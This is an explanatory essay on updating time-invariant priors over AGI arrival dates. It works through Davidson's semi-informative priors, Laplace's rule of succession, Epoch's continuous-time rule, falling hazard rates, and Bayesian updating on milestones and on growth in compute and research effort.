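# Updating time-invariant AGI priors on evidence of progress

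## Why waiting for AGI can only lower a time-invariant prior

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive. Some people now dispute whether AGI has already arrived, and forecasting the date makes sense only if you think it has not.

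Many forecasters estimate how much computation AGI would need, or how far current artificial intelligence (AI) systems fall short of it, and project forward. Davidson instead imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards received only one short update a year: how many researchers were at work, how much computation they used, and whether anybody had built AGI. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by some later year. In Bayesian statistics, this is a prior, a starting probability that further evidence can raise or lower.

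A time-invariant prior gives every year, or every unit of research effort, the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It is updated only on the fact that AGI has not arrived, so the estimated chance falls for as long as that remains true. This makes the prior awkward to use when progress is fast, because a year in which AI systems acquire a dozen new skills lowers the estimate as much as a year with no progress.

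### The hazard rate and the rule of succession

The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet. A forecaster who was certain that this rate was 1% a year would still put the chance at 1% for the fifty-first year after fifty years without AGI. But nobody is certain of the rate, and if it is constant and unknown, a long wait without AGI is evidence that it is low.

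The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated this problem with sunrises. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed a uniform prior, meaning that this probability was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

For AGI the trials have all been failures, so it is easier to follow the derivation that way round. Let p be the chance of success on each trial. If p is the true value, then N failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^N. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting weight on each value of p by that probability and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1, which gives the density (N + 1)(1 − p)^N. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under this density:

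∫ p (N + 1)(1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2), with p running from 0 to 1.

With S successes in N trials, the same steps give (S + 1)/(N + 2), which is the rule of succession. This is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, distinguishes the chance p, which never changes, from the forecaster's estimate of p, which changes from year to year.

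### Sixty-four failures

AI research conventionally dates from the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Counting each calendar year from 1957 to 2020 as one trial gives 64 failures and a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 falls to 1/67, and so on. In his summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson multiplied the yearly chances of failure from 2021 through 2036. The product is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

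Davidson did not believe this number. The same rule, applied at the start of research when there were no failures to count, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and the uniform prior leaves this out even though anyone at Dartmouth could have known it. Davidson remarked that the rule would make the same predictions for building a ladder to the moon.

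Sixty-four years of failure have not removed the early optimism from Laplace's calculation, because nothing else in it lowers the probability of AGI. Davidson compares this to a building that has stood for a month. People would not guess that it will stand for about another month, because they know how long buildings usually last. A forecaster who had begun with a lower probability for 1957 would also arrive at a lower probability for 2036.

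A second defect is that the rule's answer depends on how long a trial lasts, and nothing in the problem requires a trial to last a year. For the same history, the rule gives 83% for the first decade of research with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's reasoning but let the forecaster choose four of its settings to include some of the missing knowledge. He called the result a semi-informative prior.

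The regime start-time is the moment from which failures count, 1956 in the calculation above. The trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt. In the basic version this is a calendar year, but Davidson also built versions that count growth in research effort or in training compute. The first-trial probability is the chance assigned to success on the first trial, which is 1/2 in Laplace's rule. The more virtual successes there are, the less each failure lowers the estimate.

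The mathematics rests on the beta distribution, a family of curves over the interval from 0 to 1 that includes the uniform prior. Its two parameters behave like imaginary past observations, α virtual successes and β virtual failures, and its average, α/(α + β), is the first-trial probability. Each real failure adds one to β, so after N failures the average has fallen to α/(α + β + N). Dividing top and bottom by α, and writing γ for one over the first-trial probability, gives the chance of success on the next trial:

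1/(γ + N/α).

Laplace's rule is the case γ = 2 and α = 1. The formula has a separate term for each of the forecaster's two reasons for doubt, with γ representing how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it and N/α representing the failures since then.

Davidson preferred a value of α, the number of virtual successes, between 0.5 and 1, based on which updates seemed sensible. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, one virtual success gives an estimate of 1/200 after a hundred failures. Ten virtual successes give 1/110, which he thought too small an update, since a hundred failures in a row would be mildly surprising (a 37% event) if the true chance were 1/100. A tenth of a virtual success gives 1/1,100, which he thought far too large an update. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the report's academic reviewers, connected the choice of α to the historical comparisons behind the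 first-trial probability. If AGI clearly belonged with a set of past projects that were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty and should use more virtual successes. If the comparisons are loose and disagree with one another, the forecaster should use fewer.

The first-trial probability matters far more, and Davidson set it from four such comparisons, or reference classes.

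He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. For this class he listed 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he discounted it and took a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years as the conservative estimate, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic estimate, 50% within 50 years, corresponds to 1/50.

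Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson counted two candidates, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and derived a ceiling of 1/130 a year after adjusting for faster technological progress in modern times. He derived another ceiling, 1/100 a year, from the other transformative technologies that scientists are now pursuing, because applying a higher figure to all of them would predict implausibly many breakthroughs. Notable mathematical conjectures are resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. They had the best data but resemble AGI the least.

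Davidson called all of these arguments "fairly weak". He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 a year, with a central value of 1/300, and thought that reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years of research, or by 2255.

On these settings the chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020, is 4.2%. It is 8.9% at the top of his range and 1.5% at the bottom. The other inputs move it less. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the central figure to 4.8%, and halving the number of virtual successes lowers it to 3.6%. (Davidson's overall central estimate, about 8%, is higher because it also draws on the versions that count research effort and compute.)

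### Epoch's rule and the unit of time

Davidson dealt with the arbitrary length of a trial indirectly, by fixing the chance of AGI over a set period, such as the first twenty years of effort. A forecaster can then divide those years into months without changing the forecast, because the chance per trial shrinks as the number of trials grows. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, changed Laplace's rule itself so that the length of a trial no longer matters.

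Their example is a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If those years count as a single ten-year trial, the chance that the next ten will be quiet too is 2/3. If they count as ten one-year trials, it is 11/21. The two calculations start from different priors. Before any data, the chance of a quiet decade is 1/2 in the first and 1/11 in the second.

Sevilla and Erdil replaced trials with a continuous rate λ, the average number of events per unit of time, and looked for a prior on λ that would be the same in days as in years. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets that condition. It works when at least one event has occurred. When none has, as with AGI, the weights do not add up to a finite total and the formula returns the useless answer that the event will never happen. For this case they went back to Laplace's rule and let the trials shrink towards zero length. After T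 years without success, the chance of none in the next t years becomes 1/(1 + t/T), so the chance of an arrival is

t/(T + t).

For the earthquakes this is 10/20, or one half. For AGI, as an illustration, 64 years without success and 16 years remaining give 16/80, or 20%, the same as Laplace's figure to the nearest percent.

The agreement between Sevilla and Erdil's rule and Laplace's is not reassuring, because Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule contains the same virtual success and is too aggressive in the same cases, especially when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period is still short. For those cases they recommend a prior that takes the expected wait into account, as Davidson's does.

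"Time-invariant" means something different in Epoch's title than it does when describing a prior on AGI. Sevilla and Erdil mean that the answer does not depend on the unit of time, while a prior on AGI is time-invariant when every year, or every unit of effort, has the same unknown chance of success. Epoch's rule is invariant in both senses, because λ is also constant. Laplace's rule gives every trial the same unknown chance of success, but its answer depends on the unit of time.

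### Why the hazard falls

All of these rules produce a hazard that declines with every year of waiting, although the underlying chance is constant in each. The hazard declines because the forecaster is uncertain what that chance is, and each year without AGI makes lower values more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is either easy, with a chance of 10% a year, or hard, with a chance of 0.1% a year. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely puts the hazard at about 5%. The probability of twenty years passing without AGI is 12% if AGI is easy and 98% if it is hard. After such a wait, the weight on "easy" drops from 50% to 11%, and the hazard drops to 1.2%.

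The same thing happens with any spread of constant rates. Let g(λ) be the starting weight on each rate λ. If the rate is λ, the chance of still waiting at time t is e^(−λt). Averaged over the weights, the chance of still waiting is

S(t) = ∫ g(λ) e^(−λt) dλ.

The hazard at time t is the speed at which this chance falls, divided by the chance itself:

h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t) = ∫ λ g(λ) e^(−λt) dλ / S(t).

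The right-hand side is the average of λ under the weights as they stand at time t, after the wait so far. Differentiating once more gives

h′(t) = −(average of λ² − square of the average of λ) = −Var(λ),

where Var(λ) is the variance, the usual measure of spread, under those same weights. So the expected rate falls at a speed equal to its own variance. A variance is never negative, and therefore the hazard can never rise. It stays level only if the forecaster has put all the weight on a single rate and has nothing left to learn.

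With yearly trials, another year without AGI lowers the estimated annual probability of AGI, p, by the variance of p divided by one minus its average. For a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the estimate falls from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/365 a year later, which matches Davidson's formula.

The proof holds whatever the shape of g, so g can put some weight on a rate of zero, the possibility that nobody will ever build AGI. Davidson gave this possibility a starting weight of 10% in his central calculation. To isolate its effect, we can combine it with the calendar-year prior at 1/300. That prior gave 64 years of failure a probability of 82%, whereas failure was certain if AGI is impossible, so the weight on impossibility grows from 10% to about 12%.

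It is reasonable for the hazard to fall. Davidson argues for this with an extreme case, in which someone who thought 1/300 a year was a fair estimate in 1956 should not still think so after 10,000 years of sustained failure. He found that the decline has been modest so far. If the forecaster had been certain of 1/300 and never updated, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%, so 64 years of failure lowered the estimate by one percentage point. Anyone who used the framework to reach a figure much below 5% would be relying mainly on a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

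### From 2020 to 2026

With one virtual success, the yearly chances of failure cancel as they do in Laplace's product, so the chance of AGI in the next t years after N failures is t/(γ + N + t − 1). For a first-trial probability of 1/300, γ is 300. At the end of 2020, with N = 64 and t = 16, the formula gives 16/379, the 4.2% above. An illustrative calculation for the end of 2026, with N = 70 and t = 10, gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

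| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years of research | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The denominator is the same at both dates because the years of failure and the years remaining always add up to the 80 years between 1956 and 2036. Only the numerator changes, falling by one each year. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 falls by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

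Most of the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having six fewer years left in the forecast period, and only a little comes from a lower estimate of p. A forecaster looking ten years ahead would have said 2.7% at the end of 2020 and would say 2.6% at the end of 2026. The direction of that small change was also fixed in advance. Without AGI arriving, the result would have been 10/379 whatever AI systems learned to do between the two dates. The prior assigns probabilities only to whether AGI arrives, so it gives no likelihoods for updating on a benchmark score or a new skill.

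Davidson's interactive calculator accepts one judgement about the state of the field. Users can rule out AGI until a chosen year because they think current systems are too far from it, and the calculator then treats every year up to that point as another failure. Ruling it out until the end of 2028 roughly halved his own estimate for 2036. This setting lets forecasters lower their estimates if they find AI unimpressive, but not raise them if they find it more impressive than expected.

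### The constant chance under review

Davidson published the report with three academic reviews, one by Hájek and Strasser, one by the economist Robin Hanson and one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) contrasted ideal mathematical papers, where the assumptions are clear from the opening pages, with papers whose readers have to dig for them. Davidson's assumption of a constant chance, at least, is easy to find, because he listed it among the weaknesses of his framework and called it "of course unrealistic".

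A more pointed objection also came up in review, that the chance of success must itself change over time. If AGI needs several breakthroughs, achieving one changes the odds of achieving the rest. A government hostile to AI research or a war over one country's lead can also change the odds. There are many more such scenarios, and it is hard to be sure that a model covers them all.

Davidson's main reply was that the forecast does not need the constant chance to be literally true. The calculation can be read as a probability distribution over the total number of years that AGI will take, without any reference to trials. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives in year n of the research is about β/(β + n)², where β is 299 for a first-trial probability of 1/300. This curve declines slowly and has a long tail. A critic then has to show that another curve is more reasonable and gives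 a very different probability of AGI arriving between 2020 and 2036.

Davidson argued that the results depend on how hard AGI looked to the forecaster at the start, how much the forecaster updates on failure to develop it, and projections of research inputs. With those held fixed, he expected another framework to change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. He tested this on models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. After a few decades of simulated research, their yearly probabilities of AGI were within a factor of two of those from his framework. He called the argument inconclusive because he had tried only a few such models.

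Davidson also noted that the reply fails against any framework that singles out 2020 to 2036 as a period in which AGI is especially likely or especially unlikely. He thought it unreasonable to single out such a period from a position of deep uncertainty, and in his summary he described the defence as plausible only for a forecaster who remains agnostic about how far the field currently is from AGI. That is a fair condition for the person in isolation since 1956. Someone who has watched the systems improve can remain agnostic only by setting aside evidence they already have, and Davidson acknowledged that some people would regard it as the most important evidence there is.

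## Adding one milestone to the prior through a likelihood

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update Davidson's prior on evidence that his isolated observer never receives. This requires estimating the likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence given each possible AGI arrival date. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the likelihood.

### Bayes' rule for arrival dates

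Let P(t) be the prior probability that AGI arrives in year t, with "never" counted as one of the dates. Let P(E | t) be the probability of seeing the evidence E if t is the true date. After seeing E, the probability of year t is

P(t | E) = P(t) × P(E | t) / Σ P(s) × P(E | s),

where the sum runs over every possible date s. The denominator is the same for every date, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If E was equally probable whatever the date, the rule multiplies every year by the same number and the forecast stays where it was, however impressive E may be.

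For a single question, such as whether AGI arrives by 2036, the odds form of the rule is quicker. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 divided by its probability if AGI arrives later or never. Davidson's overall central estimate of 8% corresponds to odds of 8 to 92. An illustrative likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 24 to 92, which is a probability of 24/116, or about 21%.

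That ratio applies only to the question about 2036. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, so a forecaster who tripled the odds for 2036 and left 2100 alone would put AGI at 21% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which is impossible. Starting from the likelihood of the milestone given each possible AGI date avoids this. The ratio for any cut-off year is then the prior-weighted average likelihood for the dates before it, divided by the same average for the dates after it.

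### Ruling out dates

The simplest likelihood is 0 for dates that have passed without AGI and 1 for all others. Multiplying the prior by it and renormalizing moves the probability of the elapsed years to the remaining years, in proportion to their prior probabilities. This is the only update used in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of households that expect transformative AI (a different target from AGI). In the model, the technology needs several breakthroughs, but the households learn only that it has not arrived yet. The paper calls this passive learning and adopts it to keep the calculation manageable.

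Davidson's calculator assigns the same zero to future years that a user rules out. In 2021, Davidson allowed that the state of the field might be enough to rule out AGI for the next five years. Conditioning on no AGI by 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those two figures imply that his central mixture of priors put about 3.6% on 2021 to 2025 and 4.4% on the following eleven years. The first five years have now passed, so anyone who agrees that AGI has not arrived would get 4.6% from the mixture by updating on that fact alone.

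A likelihood of exactly zero is a strong claim about the future. Someone who thought in 2021 that the state of the field was only ten times less probable if AGI would arrive by 2025 would have used 0.1 for those years instead. With the same figures, this gives 5.0% for 2036. The change makes little difference here because both likelihoods remove most of the probability from the early years.

### The other evidence on Davidson's list

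In an appendix, Davidson sketched four kinds of evidence that could move a forecaster away from his prior. One was the gap between current systems and AGI. AI systems in 2021 beat people in many narrow domains, but he thought them far from human performance at being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. That list would need updating today. Davidson thought the gap should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years. The size of the gap and how slowly it is closing determine how many years get a low likelihood. How low that likelihood is depends on how steady progress will be and how confident the forecaster is about all of these factors. Epoch AI also noted that the framework's near-term probabilities are too high because they ignore this gap.

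Surveys of AI researchers, however, gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than Davidson did. A draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on how much compute it would take to train transformative AI gave slightly higher ones. Davidson advised readers to move towards these forecasts in proportion to their trust in them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, semi-informative priors still generally give later dates than models built from technical detail, although the gap narrows considerably under some settings.

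Moving towards someone else's forecast is a form of averaging, which differs from applying a likelihood. To update on a survey through a likelihood, a forecaster has to estimate how probable the researchers' answers would be if AGI were ten years away, and how probable if it were a hundred. If the two probabilities are similar, the survey should barely change the forecast.

The last kind of evidence was economic growth, which AGI would speed up in many models, so reasons to doubt such an acceleration are also reasons to doubt AGI. US income per head has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is evidence against an acceleration, but several extrapolations of gross world product over much longer periods predict one this century. Davidson said which way each kind of evidence should shift the probability of AGI but gave no likelihoods. He said he only wanted to give a sense of how the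 adjustment might go.

### A milestone that shares AGI's rate

Engineers who estimate the risk of rare accidents also have very few events to count, so they supplement them with precursors, which are smaller failures that can lead to an accident. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applied this method to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident. AGI forecasts can use milestones in the same way. A milestone is an achievement short of AGI, defined clearly enough that people can agree whether it has happened.

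The numbers in this example are illustrative. λ is the unknown rate at which AGI arrives, in arrivals per year. Because λ is small, it nearly equals the chance of arrival in a given year. Its prior is a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and plays the same role for rates as the beta distribution does for trials. Gamma(a, b) has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) and a mean of a/b, so a acts like a number of successes and b like a number of years of waiting. Gamma(1, 300 years) therefore represents one virtual success in 300 virtual years, and is the continuous counterpart of Davidson's prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

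Suppose that a milestone arrives c times as fast as AGI, at rate cλ, and that people have worked on both since 1956. AGI has not arrived after 64 years, and the milestone arrives for the first time in year 64. Leaving out constants, the forecaster multiplies three terms:

- the prior, e^(−300λ);
- the probability of 64 years without AGI, e^(−64λ);
- the likelihood of a first arrival of the milestone in year 64, cλ e^(−64cλ).

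The product is proportional to λ e^(−(364 + 64c)λ), which is Gamma(2, 364 + 64c). Its average, the new estimate of the yearly chance of AGI, is

2/(364 + 64c).

A forecaster who ignored the milestone would have a Gamma(1, 364) distribution and a yearly chance of 1/364, the same chance that Davidson's formula gives for the end of 2020. The milestone adds one success to the count and 64c years to the waiting time, so the estimate can go up or down.

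| | Milestone arrives in year 64: yearly chance of AGI | AGI by 2036 | Milestone still absent after year 64: yearly chance of AGI | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1/214 | 7.1% | 1/428 | 3.6% |
| c = 5 | 1/342 | 4.5% | 1/684 | 2.3% |
| c = 20 | 1/822 | 1.9% | 1/1,644 | 1.0% |
| Milestone ignored | 1/364 | 4.2% | 1/364 | 4.2% |

The forecaster's expectations in 1956 explain the pattern. Under the prior, the milestone has an even chance of arriving within 300/c years. If c is 1, that is 300 years, so an arrival after 64 years is earlier than expected and AGI looks easier. If c is 5, it is 60 years, and the milestone arrives roughly on schedule. If c is 20, it is 15 years, so an arrival after 64 years suggests the milestone was harder than expected. Since the two rates move together, AGI then looks harder too. The estimate doesn't change when 64c = 364, or c ≈ 5.7.

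Reaching a milestone can be a reason to expect AGI later, which is odd if you think of every achievement as a step forward. For example, if a forecaster in the 1950s thought a task would be nearly trivial for a machine, and it then took six decades, its completion is a reason to expect AGI later than the forecaster first thought.

One milestone can at most double the estimate, to 2/364, however hard it looked and however early it came. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 8.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2, so no single milestone in this model can give the ratio of 3 used above. The limit comes from the choice of one virtual success, because an actual success can then at most double the count. With half a virtual success, it could triple the count.

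Fixing c is a strong assumption, because it means that if the milestone turns out to be twice as hard as people thought, AGI does too. A weaker link between the two would move the estimate less in either direction. The calculation also treats the milestone only as evidence, not as something that speeds up later research or completes a required step towards AGI. Models with required steps need a different calculation. Once the milestone has arrived, further years without AGI lower the estimate again, from 1/214 at the end of 2020 to 1/217 six years later.

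### Milestones that have not arrived

If the milestone is still absent after 64 years, the likelihood is e^(−64cλ), with no factor of λ. The posterior is then Gamma(1, 364 + 64c), and the yearly chance of AGI is 1/(364 + 64c). This is below 1/364 for every positive c, because going 64 years without the milestone is less probable when the shared rate is higher.

The table's two columns of yearly chances also show the effect of the milestone's arrival. With c = 20, the estimate of a forecaster who had tracked the milestone all along doubles when it arrives, from 1/1,644 to 1/822. It stays below the 1/364 of a forecaster who had never tracked the milestone, because the long wait had lowered the estimate by more than the arrival raised it.

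*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) states that new information should not change the expected value of a belief. In its example, someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years asks a perfect oracle whether it will. Before hearing the answer, they should expect an 80% chance of moving to 0% and a 20% chance of moving to 100%, which averages 20%. A forecaster who raises the estimate when milestones arrive therefore has to lower it as time passes without them.

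Learning whether the milestone has happened must likewise leave the forecaster's expected estimate unchanged. For example, with c = 5 and 64 years without AGI, there is a 53% chance that the milestone has not happened, which would lower the estimate to 1/684, and a 47% chance that it has, which would raise it to 1/238. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 1/364, the same as the original estimate.

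The forecaster should assign 1/238 on learning only that the milestone happened at some point in the 64 years. Learning that it happened in year 64 lowers the figure to 1/342. The date matters much more for c = 20, where learning only that the milestone happened gives 1/298, a modest rise, and learning that it happened in year 64 gives 1/822. A forecaster who counts milestones without noting how long they took will be too optimistic when they came late.

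In an extreme case, AGI cannot arrive until some precursor has been visible for years. Davidson's example of such a project is a large civilisation on Mars, which nobody could build without obvious signs long beforehand. If the precursor hasn't appeared, AGI cannot arrive soon, so it makes more sense to forecast the precursor. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen did this in a working paper that Davidson drew on. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they tried to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. The announcement compares this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway.

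### Five milestones or one

With n milestones, each gets its own c and its own waiting time. Write c₁T₁ for the first milestone's rate ratio multiplied by the years people spent waiting for it, and so on. If k of the n have arrived, the posterior after 64 years without AGI is

Gamma(1 + k, 364 + c₁T₁ + … + cₙTₙ).

A milestone that has not yet been reached adds to the total waiting time but not to the count of milestones reached. As milestones accumulate, the prior matters less and the forecaster becomes more certain of λ. That is reasonable if each milestone is separate evidence about λ.

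Milestones are often not independent. Suppose a new system passes five tests in year 64, each with c = 1, and the tests are so similar that any system able to pass one could pass them all. Counting them as five independent milestones gives Gamma(6, 684) and a 13% chance of AGI by 2036. They should count as one milestone, which gives 7.1%. The error is larger in the odds form. If a forecaster gives each test a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies the ratios, the combined ratio is 243, which raises the 8% probability to 95%. A single ratio of 3 would raise it to 21%.

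The same mistake can make a forecaster too pessimistic. If five nearly identical milestones, each with c = 5, are all still absent after 64 years, treating them as independent lowers the yearly chance of AGI to 1/1,964, whereas counting only one of them gives 1/684.

Bayes' rule does not require the observations to be independent. The likelihood of two observations is the likelihood of the first times the likelihood of the second *given the first*. If a system that passes the first test is certain to pass the second, the second factor is 1 for every date, so the second pass does not change the posterior.

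Real milestones fall somewhere in between. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers named milestones that would considerably change their views on automating AI research. In the 22 transcripts that discussed this, coding ability came up eight times. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without an error. Several cited the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research nonprofit METR, and others would look for a large gain in researchers' productivity. A system that could write 10,000 correct lines would probably also manage longer tasks and make researchers more productive, so updating fully on each of these milestones would count much of the same progress several times.

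Accident analysts have the same difficulty with precursors, because the failures of different safety systems often have common causes. In *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, Yi and Bier (1998) noted that a Bayesian analysis of precursors needs a joint prior that reflects these dependencies. They built one with copulas, functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint distribution with a chosen degree of dependence. An AGI forecaster could do something similar by treating each milestone's c as uncertain and letting the errors be correlated, because if one coding test turns out to be easier than people thought, the others probably are too.

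### Evidence already in the prior

A forecaster who chooses the prior after seeing a milestone can count that milestone twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood. Suppose a forecaster would have set the first-trial probability at 1/300 in 1956 but, impressed by recent systems, sets it at 1/200. Updating on a milestone with c = 1 that arrived in year 64 then gives a yearly chance of 1/164 and a 9.1% chance of AGI by 2036. The correct figures, using the 1/300 prior, are 1/214 and 7.1%.

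Davidson tried to build his prior without using the achievements of AI research or researchers' views on when AGI will come. But he also adjusted his inputs when the resulting forecasts looked unreasonable to him, aiming for what he called "reflective equilibrium". He made those judgments in 2021, after watching the field for years. And he argued for a fairly small starting weight on AGI being impossible partly because many experts think it may be feasible in the next few decades. Such influences would be hard to avoid entirely, and their effect on his figures may be small, but a milestone from before 2021 may already have some influence on the 1/300.

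The safest remedy is to give the prior a date and count only later evidence. A forecaster who trusts that 1/300 reflects only what people could have known in 1956 can count everything since then. One who doubts it can start from the end-2020 estimate and count only what happened afterwards, including the milestones that were not reached.

### Setting c

In this model, c is the ratio of AGI's median wait to the milestone's. If AGI's median wait is 40 years and the milestone's is 8, c is 5. Anyone who has estimated both medians has therefore implied a value of c.

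Surveys contain such pairs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine learning researchers when they expected human-level machine intelligence (the survey's own target) and nearer milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel or beating the best human players at a video game. This is a better source for c than the forecaster's own hindsight, because the respondents answered before the milestones were reached. But the answers change with the field, and the 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. A forecaster updating on a success in 2018 should use the 2016 answers, since the success may have influenced the 2019 respondents.

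*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports expert forecasts of when five scenarios would occur, from narrow forms of transformative AI to something close to AGI. The forecasts for the narrow scenarios were the earliest and least uncertain. Experts may therefore know a fair amount about how hard a nearby milestone is and much less about how hard AGI is. In that case, most of the uncertainty in c comes from the difficulty of AGI, which the milestone was supposed to help estimate.

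This uncertainty can remove nearly all of a milestone's value as evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks c is equally likely to be 1 or 20, and the milestone arrives in year 64. The arrival shifts the weights slightly, to 42% on c = 1 and 58% on c = 20, and the yearly chance of AGI is 1/373, compared with 1/364 without the milestone. The forecaster learns almost nothing about AGI from the arrival, because it could mean either that AGI is easier than it seemed or that the milestone was easy and came late.

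Choosing the number of years of waiting takes as much care as choosing c. If c is 20 but nobody attempted the milestone until ten years before it arrived, it adds 200 years of waiting instead of 1,280, and the estimate rises to 1/282 instead of falling to 1/822. A modern benchmark may be only a few years old, and it is far from obvious whether to count from the benchmark's creation, from the first systems that could attempt it, or from 1956. Two people who agree on c can update in opposite directions because they chose different start dates.

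People who know the milestone well are best placed to judge how hard it is, but they may have no special insight into AGI. It would help to ask them only for their median time to the milestone, before anyone knows the result. The forecaster can then calculate c by dividing the prior's median time to AGI by the specialists' median time to the milestone. If the prior median for AGI is 300 years and specialists in 1956 had given a median of 50 years for the milestone, c would be 6, just above the break-even point.

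## Counting compute and research effort instead of years

The calendar-year prior counts 1957 and 2020 as one attempt at AGI each, although researchers did vastly more work in 2020. In the other versions of Davidson's prior, a trial is a 1% rise in either total research effort or compute, meaning the number of calculations used in the largest AI training run so far. Each trial still has the same unknown chance of success, but the number of trials in a year now depends on how fast the input grows, so the hazard per year can rise as well as fall.

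### Chance per trial and trials per year

Suppose that researchers have made x(t) trials by time t, and let λ be the unknown chance of AGI per trial. Putting x(t) in place of the years of waiting in the earlier derivation gives

h(t) = (average of λ after x(t) failures) × x′(t),

where x′(t) is the number of trials per year. In words, the hazard is the expected chance per unit of input multiplied by the growth of the input. As before, the expected chance can only fall while AGI fails to arrive, but the growth of the input depends on budgets and hiring and can go either way.

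If an input grows by a factor of G in a year, that year contains ln G / ln 1.01 steps of 1%. That is about 160 steps for compute that grows fivefold a year, and about 35 for compute that doubles every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. A forecaster with the same view of λ in both cases should give the fast year more than four times the hazard of the slow one.

Fast growth does not by itself make the hazard climb from one year to the next. Differentiating the formula gives

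h′(t) = (average of λ) × x″(t) − Var(λ) × x′(t)².

The variance term is the decline from learning that AGI is hard. The x″ term is nonzero only when the number of trials per year changes. An input that grows by the same percentage every year gives the same number of trials every year, so x″ is zero and the hazard drifts down from a high level. The hazard rises when growth speeds up, as compute growth did in the 2010s. According to Davidson, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, while compute also got cheaper.

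### Researcher-years

To justify counting percentage rises in research effort, Davidson started from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology, r the number of researchers at work and δ a positive constant. Then

dA/dt = δ r A^φ.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive and make new ideas harder to find if it is negative. Davidson assumed φ is below 1 because the research workforce grew exponentially during the twentieth century while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. With a φ of 1 or more, the larger workforce should have made technology grow faster and faster.

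Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over time gives

A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) = δR,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. Solving for A,

A = kR^m, with m = 1/(1−φ) and k = [(1−φ)δ]^m.

A 1% rise in R therefore multiplies the technology level A by 1.01^m, however large R already is. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%. Davidson then assumed that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance is also the same for every 1% rise in R.

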